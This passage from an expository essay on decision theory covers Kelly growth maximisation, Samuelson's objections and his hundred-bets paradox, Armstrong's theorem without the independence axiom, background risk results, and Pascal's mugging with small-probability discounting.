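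The investor bets because the coin might be heavily biased in its favour, in which case wealth it builds up now will multiply many times over. It doesn't need to bet to gain information, because it sees every toss either way. A more cautious investor, with γ = −1, should instead bet less when more tosses remain. If it thinks the odds are two to one in its favour, it should bet 17.2% of its wealth with one toss left and nothing with 22 left. The logarithmic investor can ignore the number of tosses left. When its current estimate p of the chance of winning is above one half, it bets a share 2p − 1 of its wealth.

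Ferguson and Gilstein also extend the exponential case to investments over time. The investor stakes the same number of dollars however rich it is, so it must be able to borrow freely. With interest, a dollar won early grows before the final date. If money doubles between the end of a bet and that date, the investor should stake half as much as a short-sighted exponential scorer would.

### Can utilities from successive bets be added?

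Many models of repeated decisions assign a utility to each stage and add these utilities up. Megiddo (2023) argues in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* that this conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

He considers a choice between A, a sure $400, and B, a 50% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1,000 has a utility of 1, then the utility of $400 is α, the probability at which the agent finds a gamble for $1,000 as good as a sure $400. B has a utility of ½, so an agent with α above ½ chooses A.

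Now repeat the choice n times, with independent draws. If utilities add up, choosing A k times and B the other n − k times has a utility of

αk + ½(n − k).

If α is above ½, the agent should choose A every time, however large n is. But n draws of B pay $500n on average, and the chance that they pay more than $400n approaches 1 as n grows. Megiddo concludes that the agent must prefer B every time once n is large enough, so utilities cannot be additive.

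Megiddo assumes that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including the reduction of a multi-stage gamble to the probabilities of its final outcomes, that payoffs are never negative, and that only the total cash matters. The last step of his argument doesn't follow from these assumptions. An exponential agent with a = 0.001 values B at $380 and n draws of B at $380n, which is less than $400n. With 1,000 draws, the chance of doing worse than the sure $400,000 is less than one in a billion, but this agent still prefers the sure amount. This preference violates none of the axioms, though it may seem absurdly cautious. To reach his conclusion, Megiddo needs to rule out such extreme caution.

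Utilities of cash can't generally be added, because if u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y) for all amounts, and more money is always better, u must be linear. An agent with exponential utility can still make each choice separately. Its utility of the total isn't a sum, but it makes the same choices as an agent that adds utilities.

Megiddo replaces the fixed utility of a second payment with one that depends on the first:

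U(r₂ | r₁) = u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁).

With u(x) = ln(1 + x) and two rounds, an agent that won $1,000 in the first round should choose B in the second, because B adds an average of 0.347 to its utility, compared with 0.336 for A. If it received $400 or nothing, it should choose A. Working backwards, Megiddo finds that the best policy is to choose A in both rounds, which gives a utility of 6.686, compared with 6.624 for starting with B. An agent that scores each round separately would make the same choices here, but it could not respond to an early win.

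An agent that cares about when it receives things can still add utilities across periods. Toda (2017), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming*, describes a problem Samuelson studied in 1969, in which an investor spends some of its wealth in each period and maximises a discounted sum of power utilities, one for each period's spending. An outcome here is the whole list of amounts spent at different times, and the sum is a valid von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for that list. Megiddo's objection applies to models in which all the payments go into a single pool of money.

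### Maximising long-run growth

Some writers argue that logarithmic utility is correct, as well as convenient, when results multiply. The idea goes back to John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth at each step gives the fastest long-run growth.

Suppose a coin toss increases whatever you stake by 50% or reduces it by 40%, with equal chances. You can stake the same share of your wealth on each toss and keep the rest in cash. Maximising expected utility gives a stake of a quarter for logarithmic utility, a half for square-root utility and everything for linear utility. Starting with $100, the results after 100 tosses are:

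| Share staked | Average wealth | Median wealth | Sure amount of equal value to a square-root investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $346 | $186 | $254 |
| A half | $1,181 | $100 | $346 |
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.52 | $94 |

A few enormous wins produce the high averages in the lower rows. For an investor who stakes everything, one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the investor is almost certain to be ruined in the long run.

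By the law of large numbers, the average growth per toss in the logarithm of wealth approaches its expected value, so the investor with the highest expected logarithm will almost certainly pull ahead. If two people bet on the same tosses, the one who stakes a quarter of their wealth has a 69% chance of being richer after 100 tosses than the one who stakes half, and a 96% chance after 1,000.

The physicist Ole Peters bases his approach, called ergodicity economics, on this difference between averages and what happens to one person over time. A quantity is ergodic if its average over possible outcomes equals its average over a long period. When people stake everything on each toss, their average wealth grows by 5% per toss, but a single person who keeps playing loses about 5% per toss in the long run. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters argues that Daniel Bernoulli,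 who proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century, inadvertently replaced the average over outcomes with the growth rate over time.

On this view, an agent's utility function should come from how its wealth changes rather than from its taste for risk. Maximising growth over time requires linear utility if gains and losses add, and logarithmic utility if they multiply. The earlier table lists these two utility functions as always safe, so a growth maximiser in either setting can score each decision separately.

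### Switching people between adding and multiplying

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested whether people adjust in this way. Eighteen participants each spent two days choosing between gambles in a brain scanner. They began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched how different images changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, up to 428 kroner, and on the other, each image multiplied their wealth by a factor between about a half and two.

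They then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of being the outcome. They didn't see the results as they went. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten randomly selected outcomes to the participants' wealth.

Meder and colleagues fitted a power-type utility function to the choices, with a risk-aversion number that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. Maximising growth predicts that this number rises by 1 from the adding day to the multiplying day, while a fixed power utility of wealth predicts no change. The average increase was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and every participant became more risk-averse.

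A simpler test gives weaker support. In 25 of the choices each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. On the multiplying day, people made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time. On the adding day they should have leaned towards the linear choice, but the split was almost even, with 49% logarithmic. The prediction for the adding day also doesn't account for the rule that participants couldn't end the experiment in debt. Meder and colleagues make no claim beyond these participants and this kind of task.

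Only ten outcomes counted each day, so the participants did not face the long run for which growth maximisation has its special guarantee. They may have followed a good rule of thumb for compounding, but their choices can't show whether they should have wanted to maximise growth.

### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted 2011), accepted that a growth maximiser is virtually certain to end up richer over a long sequence, but denied that this makes growth maximisation the best strategy. For an investor with any power utility other than the logarithm, growth maximisation is worse than the investor's own best strategy however many periods there are, and it never becomes a good approximation to that strategy.

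The square-root investor in the coin example shows why. It values its own policy, staking half its wealth, as highly as a sure $346, and the growth maximiser's policy as highly as a sure $254. After 1,000 tosses, it would value its own policy about 22 times as highly as the growth maximiser's, despite a 96% chance of ending up poorer. In the other 4% of cases it can be richer by a huge multiple, and its utility function gives these cases a lot of weight. The law of large numbers implies that the growth maximiser will probably be ahead, but it doesn't determine how much a small chance of a much larger fortune is worth.

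Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 with *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He granted that an investor who maximises growth would probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

Peters thinks that treating utility as a matter of taste is dangerous, because people can use it to justify reckless behaviour. He criticises Bernoulli for accepting the square root as an alternative to the logarithm, since the square root has no similar connection with growth over time. The table partly supports him, because the square-root investor's median wealth hasn't grown after 100 tosses. Anyone who mainly cares about their typical result has good reason to stake less. But caring mainly about the typical result is itself an attitude to risk, and Samuelson didn't have to share it.

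Growth maximisation can also be too risky for cautious investors. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each returning $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. Starting with $1,000, the growth maximiser had a median final wealth of $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 130 runs ended at or below $1,000, the worst with $18. Staking half as much reduced the median to $8,043 and the number of runs ending at or below $1,000 to 46. Ziemba defends Kelly's growth-maximising method as a practical tool, often with stakes reduced in this way, but concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

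### A rule for combining acceptable gambles

*Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (Wheeler, 2025) builds compounding into the rules of coherence. It starts from a theory that represents a person's uncertainty by the set of gambles they find acceptable. One of the theory's axioms requires anyone who accepts f and g to accept f + g. A linear scorer can safely obey this axiom, since the sum of two gambles with non-negative averages also has a non-negative average.

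For proportional returns above −100%, Wheeler replaces the sum with

f ⊕ g = (1 + f)(1 + g) − 1.

When returns compound, a 10% return followed by a 20% return gives 32%, not 30%. For two compounded returns f and g, ln(1 + f) and ln(1 + g) add up. An agent can therefore accept every gamble for which the expected value of ln(1 + return) is at least zero, and any combination of those gambles will also meet this condition, even if they depend on the same event.

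Wheeler also proposes a general version, in which any suitable utility function u defines its own way of combining gambles, u⁻¹(u(f) + u(g)). But choosing a utility function doesn't change how money combines. He counts exponential utility as suitable, although the formula is sometimes undefined for it. With a = 0.01, combining two gains of $100 requires taking the logarithm of a negative number, e^(−1) + e^(−1) − 1.

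According to Wheeler, only the logarithm meets all his requirements, one of which is that the rule must preserve the long-run growth rate. Someone with square-root utility has no reason to accept that requirement. They would stake 60% of their wealth on each toss of a coin that gains 50% or loses 40% of the stake, but Wheeler's logarithmic test rejects this stake because wealth would shrink in the long run.

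## Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Paul Samuelson once offered his colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They could choose the side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets, since the law of averages would then make him virtually sure to come out ahead. Samuelson told the story in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) to argue that his colleague had made a mistake.

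Together, the hundred bets gain $5,000 on average. The colleague loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer, a chance of about 1 in 2,300. He could lose as much as $10,000, but only by losing every toss. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's opinion that "no sane person would reject" this package.

Suppose Samuelson had instead offered the hundred bets one at a time, and his colleague had scored each by its own gain or loss. The colleague would have refused them all, and so missed a package he said he wanted. Either his caution about single bets was costing him a lot or, as Samuelson thought, he was wrong to want the package.

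### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it might reach during a sequence of such bets, it must also refuse the whole sequence, however long. For a hundred bets, these levels range from $9,900 below the colleague's starting wealth to $19,800 above it, the results of losing or winning all of the first 99.

The proof works backwards. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the agent's wealth is still in this range, so adding the hundredth bet lowers its expected utility. It therefore prefers 99 bets to 100. For the same reason, it prefers 98 bets to 99, and so on down to none:

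EU(100 bets) < EU(99 bets) < … < EU(1 bet) < EU(no bets).

Samuelson's own explanation began with the first bet, which he called unwise to accept. Stefánsson cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's objection that someone who knows more bets are coming might accept the first for the sake of the others. Starting from the last bet avoids this problem. Each step compares two packages, so the argument also doesn't require the agent to decide on the bets one by one. This matters because Samuelson stipulated that his colleague could not stop partway through.

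An exponential agent with a = 0.005 illustrates the theorem. For a single bet, the expectation of exp(−ax) is

½(e^(−1) + e^(0.5)) ≈ 1.008.

This is slightly above 1, the score for refusing, so the agent refuses. It considers the bet equivalent to losing $1.65, and because its certainty equivalents for independent gambles add up, it considers a hundred bets equivalent to losing $165. Nearly all of the harm in its calculation comes from cases where it wins 25 or fewer bets and loses at least $2,500. The chance of this is less than one in three million.

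Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred smaller bets, each with an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. The same exponential agent values the hundred small bets together at about $49. Their average gain is $50, the same as that of the single large bet, but they divide the risk into smaller parts. Taking a hundred large bets instead adds risk, just as an insurance company that insures twice as many ships doubles its greatest possible loss. The company's owners can reduce their own risk by sharing it among more owners.

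Samuelson also considered a rule that might have led his colleague to his answer, which is to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. This rule favors taking a hundred bets over taking none. It also favors taking two, which have a 75% chance of making money, but the colleague said he would refuse two. The rule would also have him accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

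The rule can even produce circular preferences. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y brings nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But if X and Z are independent, it ranks Z above X, because X comes out ahead only when the small gain and the small loss occur together, and the probability of that is only a little more than a quarter.

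### How much caution the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the agent would refuse the bet at every wealth level in a range $29,700 wide. An agent with exponential utility makes the same choices at any wealth, so if it refuses the bet at one level, it refuses at all of them. Agents with other utility functions can also meet the condition if they are cautious enough throughout the range.

An exponential agent is indifferent to Samuelson's bet when ½(e^(−200a) + e^(100a)) = 1, which gives a ≈ 0.00481. If a is higher, the agent refuses the bet. It then also refuses an even chance of losing $145 or winning any amount, because the possible loss alone makes the expectation of exp(−ax) at least ½e^(145a), which is more than 1.

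Rabin recounts a similar example by Hansson. An exponential agent that is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21 must prefer the $7 to a one-in-three chance of any prize, however large. These consequences are much stranger than refusing a single bet out of dislike for losses. Someone who takes them seriously will probably conclude that the colleague should have accepted the single bet, or that his reason for refusing it had nothing to do with his total wealth.

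### Expected utility maximisers who agree with the colleague

The psychologist Lola Lopes thought the colleague's answer was so sensible that it counted against expected utility theory. Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983) defended the theory in *Risk*. They suggested that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and that shifting this point can reverse their preferences.

An agent can in fact share the colleague's preferences and still maximise expected utility, if its utility function has a kink. Suppose that each dollar above its present wealth adds 1 to its utility, while each dollar below subtracts 2.5. One bet scores

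½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25,

so the agent refuses it. Two bets have a one-in-four chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. They score

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25,

so the agent accepts two.

This doesn't contradict Samuelson's theorem, because the agent would accept a single bet if it were a little richer or poorer. A gift of $34 would be enough. Samuelson foresaw this and called it a quibble, since anyone could move his colleague away from the kink by giving him a dollar and then offering the bet again. The colleague would presumably have refused the bet the next day too, whatever he had spent. The kink would have to move with his wealth for him to keep refusing, and an agent whose kink moves this way may want to quit halfway through a pair of bets.

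Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, goes further and argues that accepting a long sequence of individually unacceptable bets is both consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Whether an agent does so depends on how quickly its utility falls as its losses grow. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, gives a condition that is easy to apply. First find the value of a at which an exponential agent is indifferent to a single bet, which is 0.00481 for Samuelson's. An agent eventually accepts a long enough sequence if its disutility from a loss of x dollars grows no faster than e^(bx) for some b below that value. (It must also regard at least some gains as worth having.)

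This is because the chance of an overall loss shrinks exponentially as the number of bets grows. If the disutility the agent assigns to losses grows at a slower exponential rate, the gains eventually outweigh the losses. The kinked agent's disutility grows only linearly, so it meets this condition.

Economists usually assume that people become less cautious as they get richer. The colleague would probably win money, which on this assumption would make him more willing to bet, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that his theorem might not apply if the bet became acceptable at higher wealth. But an agent of this type also becomes more cautious as it gets poorer. If it refuses the bet now, it must be at least as cautious as the exponential agent with a = 0.00481 at some level of wealth between $100 below and $200 above its current one. It is then at least that cautious at every lower level, so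 its disutility from large losses grows too quickly to meet Hammarlid's condition.

Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, proves that an agent like this needs more wealth to accept a larger package of small favourable bets. He finds the same pattern in numerical examples with larger bets. If the agent's utility is −1/W, where W is its wealth, it needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. An agent with $410 would accept one bet but refuse a package of two.

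Whelan also considers people with $10,001, just enough to survive a hundred losses. He measures their caution by a number that is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/W. Only people above 48 would refuse the single bet, while everyone above 8.5 would refuse the hundred. So people between 8.5 and 48 would accept one bet and refuse a hundred, the opposite of what the colleague wanted to do, and nobody on this scale would refuse one and accept a hundred.

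Ross and Whelan reach different conclusions partly because they consider different agents and offers. In Ross's theory, an agent can lose money without limit, and its utility must not fall too fast as its losses grow. Whelan offers people only bets they can afford to lose. He also points out that the option to stop can matter. Gollier showed in 1996 that people who become less cautious as they get richer will accept bets in a sequence that they would refuse alone, as long as they can stop after losing. The colleague did not have that option, because he had promised to play all hundred bets.

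The colleague can therefore be an expected utility maximiser, but only if his caution is concentrated near his current wealth. Loss aversion is a more plausible explanation of his refusal. It accounts for how important the possible $100 loss felt to him, but it doesn't show that he was right to act on that feeling.

### Can the last bet be judged in isolation?

Stefánsson defends the colleague by giving up expected utility theory. He reconstructs Samuelson's argument from two principles: transitivity, which he grants, and what he calls event-wise dominance. The second principle applies to any way of dividing up the possible circumstances. If the agent likes one option at least as much as another in every circumstance in the division, and more in some, it must prefer that option overall.

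In Samuelson's argument, each item on the list is a possible result of the first 99 tosses. Whatever that result is, the colleague would rather not add the hundredth bet, so the principle requires him to prefer the package of 99 bets to the package of 100. Tversky and Bar-Hillel considered the assumptions of a similar argument unobjectionable. Stefánsson thinks they overlooked the difference between this principle and a weaker one, which requires a list detailed enough to settle every outcome. If the list also specifies the hundredth toss, the package of 100 is better whenever the colleague wins that toss, so the weaker principle doesn't rank the two packages.

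Stefánsson's own example uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

If a cautious person knew the ticket was one of the first 34, they might choose B, which would then be a sure $2,400. If they knew it was one of the others, they wouldn't care which bet they had. Yet before the draw they might prefer A, because they are likely to get nothing with either bet and A has the larger prize. Event-wise dominance forbids this combination of preferences. The same combination appears in the $1 million and $3 million example at the start, and it violates the independence axiom.

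So Samuelson's argument won't persuade anyone who already rejects independence. It works only if the colleague's attitude to one more bet should stay the same when he already holds 99, which the colleague denied. But Stefánsson reports an argument by the philosopher Johanna Thoma that theories which allow such preferences give different advice about a bet depending on whether the agent considers it alone or as one of a lifetime's bets. A complete defence of the colleague would therefore have to justify both his violation of event-wise dominance and his decision to consider the single bet on its own.

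### A theorem without the independence axiom

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, shows that an agent without the axiom that considers all its bets together must behave almost as if only the average mattered. He keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and replaces independence with two conditions.

- **Narrowness.** For every ε above 0, there is some δ above 0 such that the agent prefers any gamble with an average of μ > 0 and a standard deviation below δμ to a sure (1 − ε)μ.
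- **No love of risk.** The agent never prefers a gamble with an average of μ > 0 to a sure μ.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. Samuelson's bet has an average of $50, and both its results are $150 from that average, so its standard deviation is $150. Narrowness requires that the agent treat a gamble as nearly as good as getting its average for certain if the standard deviation is small enough compared with the average.

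Suppose the agent will be able to accept or refuse n independent gambles, each with an average of β > 0 and a standard deviation below K. Armstrong's theorem is that, for any ε, the agent must accept at least a share 1 − ε of them once n is large enough. The proof has four steps:

1. If the agent accepts every gamble, the average total is nβ.
2. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up across independent gambles. The variance of the total is therefore less than nK², and its standard deviation is less than K√n.
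3. Divided by the average, this is less than K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero. Once n is at least (K/(βδ))², the narrowness condition applies, and the agent prefers accepting everything to a sure (1 − ε)nβ.
4. If the agent refuses more than εn gambles, its average total is below (1 − ε)nβ. Since it doesn't love risk, it likes this no more than a sure sum of that average, which is worse than accepting everything.

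For Samuelson's bet, the standard deviation of the total is 3/√n times its average. This ratio is 30% for a hundred bets and 3% for ten thousand. If an agent values any gamble with a ratio below 5% at more than nine tenths of its average, it must accept at least 90% of the bets when offered more than 3,600. The theorem doesn't determine whether it should accept a hundred, because the conditions don't specify how small δ has to be.

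Armstrong also extends the result to gambles with different averages, as long as every average exceeds some fixed positive amount. The agent must then accept gambles that make up nearly all of the total average gain. Armstrong concludes that aggregating gambles brings the agent close to maximizing expected utility.

After readers objected, Armstrong clarified that someone has to choose the utility function in advance. Averages and standard deviations depend on the units, and a different utility function can turn a narrow gamble into a wide one. Without independence, the theorem doesn't determine which function is right. If the units are dollars, the agent ends up nearly maximising its average number of dollars. So the theorem explains why an agent might take expectations, but it assumes a utility function has already been chosen.

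The theorem also compares whole policies, so an agent that satisfies Armstrong's conditions for single gambles but scores each gamble separately could still refuse all n. The kinked agent, for example, satisfies both conditions and accepts two of Samuelson's bets as a pair, but it would refuse every bet if it judged each from a fresh starting point. Only an agent that adds up the results before applying its caution benefits from the total's narrow spread.

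### Why Samuelson and Armstrong can both be right

Samuelson's agent refuses every package of bets, however large, while Armstrong's must accept nearly all the bets in a large enough package. No agent can meet both sets of assumptions, because Samuelson's assumptions rule out narrowness.

The exponential agent with a = 0.005 values n of Samuelson's bets at −$1.65n. Their average total is $50n, and the spread becomes as small as you like compared with this average, but the agent never comes to value the package at anything close to $50n. For a normally distributed gamble, its certainty equivalent is

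μ − aσ²/2,

where σ is the standard deviation. If σ is a fixed fraction of μ, the deduction grows with the square of the stakes, while the average grows only in proportion to them. This agent therefore regards a gamble that averages $4 million, with a standard deviation of $40,000, as worth nothing. A result below zero would be a hundred standard deviations from the average.

Narrowness rules out this behaviour, because the same δ has to work however large the stakes are. It also supplies the assumption missing from Megiddo's argument about repeated choices between $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000. Given enough draws of the gamble, an agent that accepts narrowness will value them at more than $450 each, so it must prefer them to the sure payments.

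But Armstrong's condition excludes more than exponential utility. Suppose an agent's utility falls without limit as its wealth approaches zero, as the logarithm does. A gamble can have a tiny spread compared with its average and still include a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. This agent would refuse the gamble however good the average, which violates narrowness. Some people will see this as a fault in the agent, but anyone who thinks we shouldn't agree in advance to disregard ruin just because it is unlikely has no reason to accept Armstrong's condition.

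### Linked bets, rare disasters and compounding

Armstrong's proof requires the gambles to be independent. If each pair of Samuelson's bets had a correlation of 0.1, a hundred of them would have a standard deviation of about $4,950, almost as large as the $5,000 average. Adding more bets would barely help, since the standard deviation would never fall below about 95% of the average. If all hundred bets depended on the same toss, the colleague would have an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000.

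Dependence between rounds matters less when it fades with time. Hammarlid gives an example in which the agent either wins $2 or loses $1 in each round. Its chance of winning is 1 in 2 after a win but only 7 in 24 after a loss. An agent that has just lost therefore loses 12.5 cents on average in the next round, but over many rounds it gains an average of about 10.5 cents a round. Because each result has little effect on results far in the future, the spread of the total over n rounds grows roughly as √n. Hammarlid shows that an agent whose dread of losses grows slowly enough will accept a long sequence of these rounds.

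The proof also relies on a limit on the standard deviation, so it doesn't cover gambles with a finite average but an infinite standard deviation. It covers some other gambles only in principle, because the agent would have to face so many of them. For example, a gamble that usually gains $100 but has a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing $1 million gains about $50 on average, the same as Samuelson's bet, but its standard deviation is about $7,070. The agent that needed 3,600 of Samuelson's bets would need about eight million of these before the theorem implied that it should accept 90% of them. The theorem therefore gives no guidance to someone who expects to meet a few thousand such gambles in their life.

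When bets compound, the spread of outcomes grows faster than the average. In the previous section's example, a coin toss increased the stake by 50% or reduced it by 40%. If someone stakes everything on each of 100 tosses, the standard deviation of their final wealth is about 4,600 times the average. Measured in dollars, the spread never narrows relative to the average, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent can make it apply by measuring results in the logarithm of wealth, but the theorem doesn't justify choosing that measure.

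### Expected utility after an unlikely event

Armstrong's agent comes close to expected utility because it faces many gambles. An agent's preferences can also come close to expected utility when it reaches a decision it was unlikely to face. *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) builds on economist Mark Machina's proposal that an agent can violate independence and still keep to its plans if it continues to take account of things that could have happened but didn't. Border and Segal prove that if such an agent's preferences are also smooth, they become arbitrarily close to expected utility preferences once an event of low enough probability has occurred.

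A simple rule illustrates why. Suppose an agent scores its whole prospect by the average minus k times the variance, where k is a positive number. This is not an expected utility, because the variance involves the square of the average. With probability p, the agent will face a choice of some gamble L, and otherwise it gets a gamble with average m. To keep to its original ranking of whole prospects, it should choose the L with the highest value of

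E[L] − k(Var[L] + (1 − p)(E[L] − m)²).

As p approaches zero, this approaches E[L − k(L − m)²], the expected value of the utility function u(x) = x − k(x − m)². This happens because a choice made after an unlikely event could have changed the whole prospect only slightly. A smooth function is almost linear over a small change, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

This utility function depends on m, the average of what would have happened otherwise. So the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser at this point, but it might have had a different utility function if those alternative outcomes had been different. To keep to its plan, the agent must also remember them. An agent that scores each decision separately ignores them, and the theorem does not help it.

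Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, shows that the result has limits, because preferences can be dynamically consistent without approaching expected utility. On a diagram where each curve connects equally good gambles, only one curve has to be straight. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, prove more generally that if an agent's choices almost satisfy the axioms, some utility function that describes them is near one of the standard form. They also calculate how near.

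### Bets on top of the risks an agent already has

The colleague didn't need a hundred bets from Samuelson, because he already faced many other risks. His investments might fall in value, or illness might reduce his income. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) show that such risks can make refusing a small favourable bet a dominated choice.

Mu and colleagues prove that anyone who respects dominance must accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 if their other risks are independent of the bet, have exponential tails and have a standard deviation above $200. This is because accepting the bet gives them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of wealth as refusing it. This holds even if they don't maximise expected utility and don't dislike risk.

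To see how this is possible, look at the bad end of the distribution. Suppose that the chance of ending up below a very low level of wealth falls by a factor of e for every λ dollars that the level falls. If the agent accepts the bet and wins, its other risks have to turn out $11 worse to push it below a given level, which multiplies the chance by e^(−11/λ). If it loses the bet, they need only turn out $10 less badly, which multiplies the chance by e^(10/λ). On average, accepting the bet multiplies the chance by

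½(e^(−11/λ) + e^(10/λ)).

This is at most 1 when λ is at least about $110. The bet then doesn't make very bad outcomes more likely, even though it can lose money.

The expression is the same as an exponential agent's score for the bet, with a = 1/λ. Mu and colleagues use this similarity to prove the general theorem. They define the riskiness of a bet as 1/a, where a is the value at which an exponential agent would be indifferent to it. At each point on the background risk's probability curve, λ describes how quickly the curve rises on a proportional scale, and they define the size of the background risk as the smallest such λ. Accepting the bet is dominant exactly when its average is positive and its riskiness is no greater than this size.

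The table gives the standard deviation of background risk that is enough to make various even-chance bets dominant. The Laplace and logistic distributions have exponential tails. The normal distribution has thinner tails, so its column assumes average wealth of $100,000 and a legal limit on losses that keeps wealth from falling below zero. The row for Samuelson's bet applies the same formulas to his figures.

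| Win / lose | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with limited losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $200 / $100 (Samuelson's) | $294 | $377 | $4,563 |
| $550 / $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |
| $1,100 / $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

These are modest amounts for many investors. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in a fund that tracks large American companies has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after a day and $15,000 after a year. Some kinds of agent need even less background risk. With typical parameters for prospect theory, which includes a strong aversion to losses, $62 of background risk is enough for the $11 bet under any of the three distributions.

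The theorem depends on extreme losses being possible. If the background risk had a fixed worst outcome, accepting the bet would make the worst possible total $10 worse, so accepting could not dominate refusing. A person who cared only about that worst total would refuse. But Mu and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would refuse a very favourable bet because of a negligible change to the worst case. The legal limit on losses also removes the problem.

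An exponential agent that refuses the $11 bet when offered it alone doesn't contradict the theorem, even though independent risks never change its choices while its expected utility is finite. When the background risk is large enough for the theorem to apply, the agent's expected utility is minus infinity whether it accepts or refuses, so it can't use expected utility to compare the two options and has no grounds for refusing.

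Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory can combine caution about small bets, respect for dominance, and attention to people's other risks. Changing the utility function doesn't remove the conflict, and neither does replacing expected utility with prospect theory. Anyone who prefers more money to less and has enough background risk, but still refuses the $11 bet, must be scoring it separately. They cite a survey by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of an American bank's clients, who had a median wealth of more than $10 million. Of these clients, 71% refused a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500.

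## Ignoring small risks one decision at a time

Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet because he gave so much weight to the possible loss. An agent can also go wrong by ignoring a possible loss because it is unlikely. Some decision rules round small probabilities down to zero and then maximise expected utility. Another rule chooses the option with the best median result, regardless of how good or bad the results far from the median are. Both kinds of rule handle some notorious single decisions well, but they can do great harm over a series of decisions.

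### Pascal's mugging and gambles with no mean

A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If your utility has no lower limit, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him maximises your expected utility. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, this thought experiment first appeared in a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it Pascal's mugging. Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses a version in which the mugger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his money.

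An agent that treats a one-in-a-trillion chance as zero keeps its money. A median maximiser also keeps its money, because the median result of paying is losing five dollars.

The St Petersburg game is also worth only a modest amount under both rules. In this game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays you $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of flips adds $1 to the average payout, which is therefore infinite. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game, proposed neglecting very improbable cases. If we ignore every result with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, only games that end within 13 flips count, and the game is worth about $13. The median payout is no more than $4.

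Some gambles have no average at all, not even an infinite one. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but extreme results are common enough that the average of repeated draws never settles on a value. An agent that maximises average money can't score such a gamble, while a median maximiser values it at the centre of the curve.

Another way to refuse the mugger is to use a bounded utility function. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility imply such a bound, so the mugger can't raise the stakes forever. But bounded utility has odd consequences, such as preferring to save some very large number of people for certain over an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry describes believing the mugger less as his claims grow. If the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ, he gains nothing by naming a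 larger number. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a solution within classical decision theory, based on the idea that there could be many muggers.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest way to ignore small probabilities is to delete every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then maximise expected utility. Kosonen calls this Naive Discounting.

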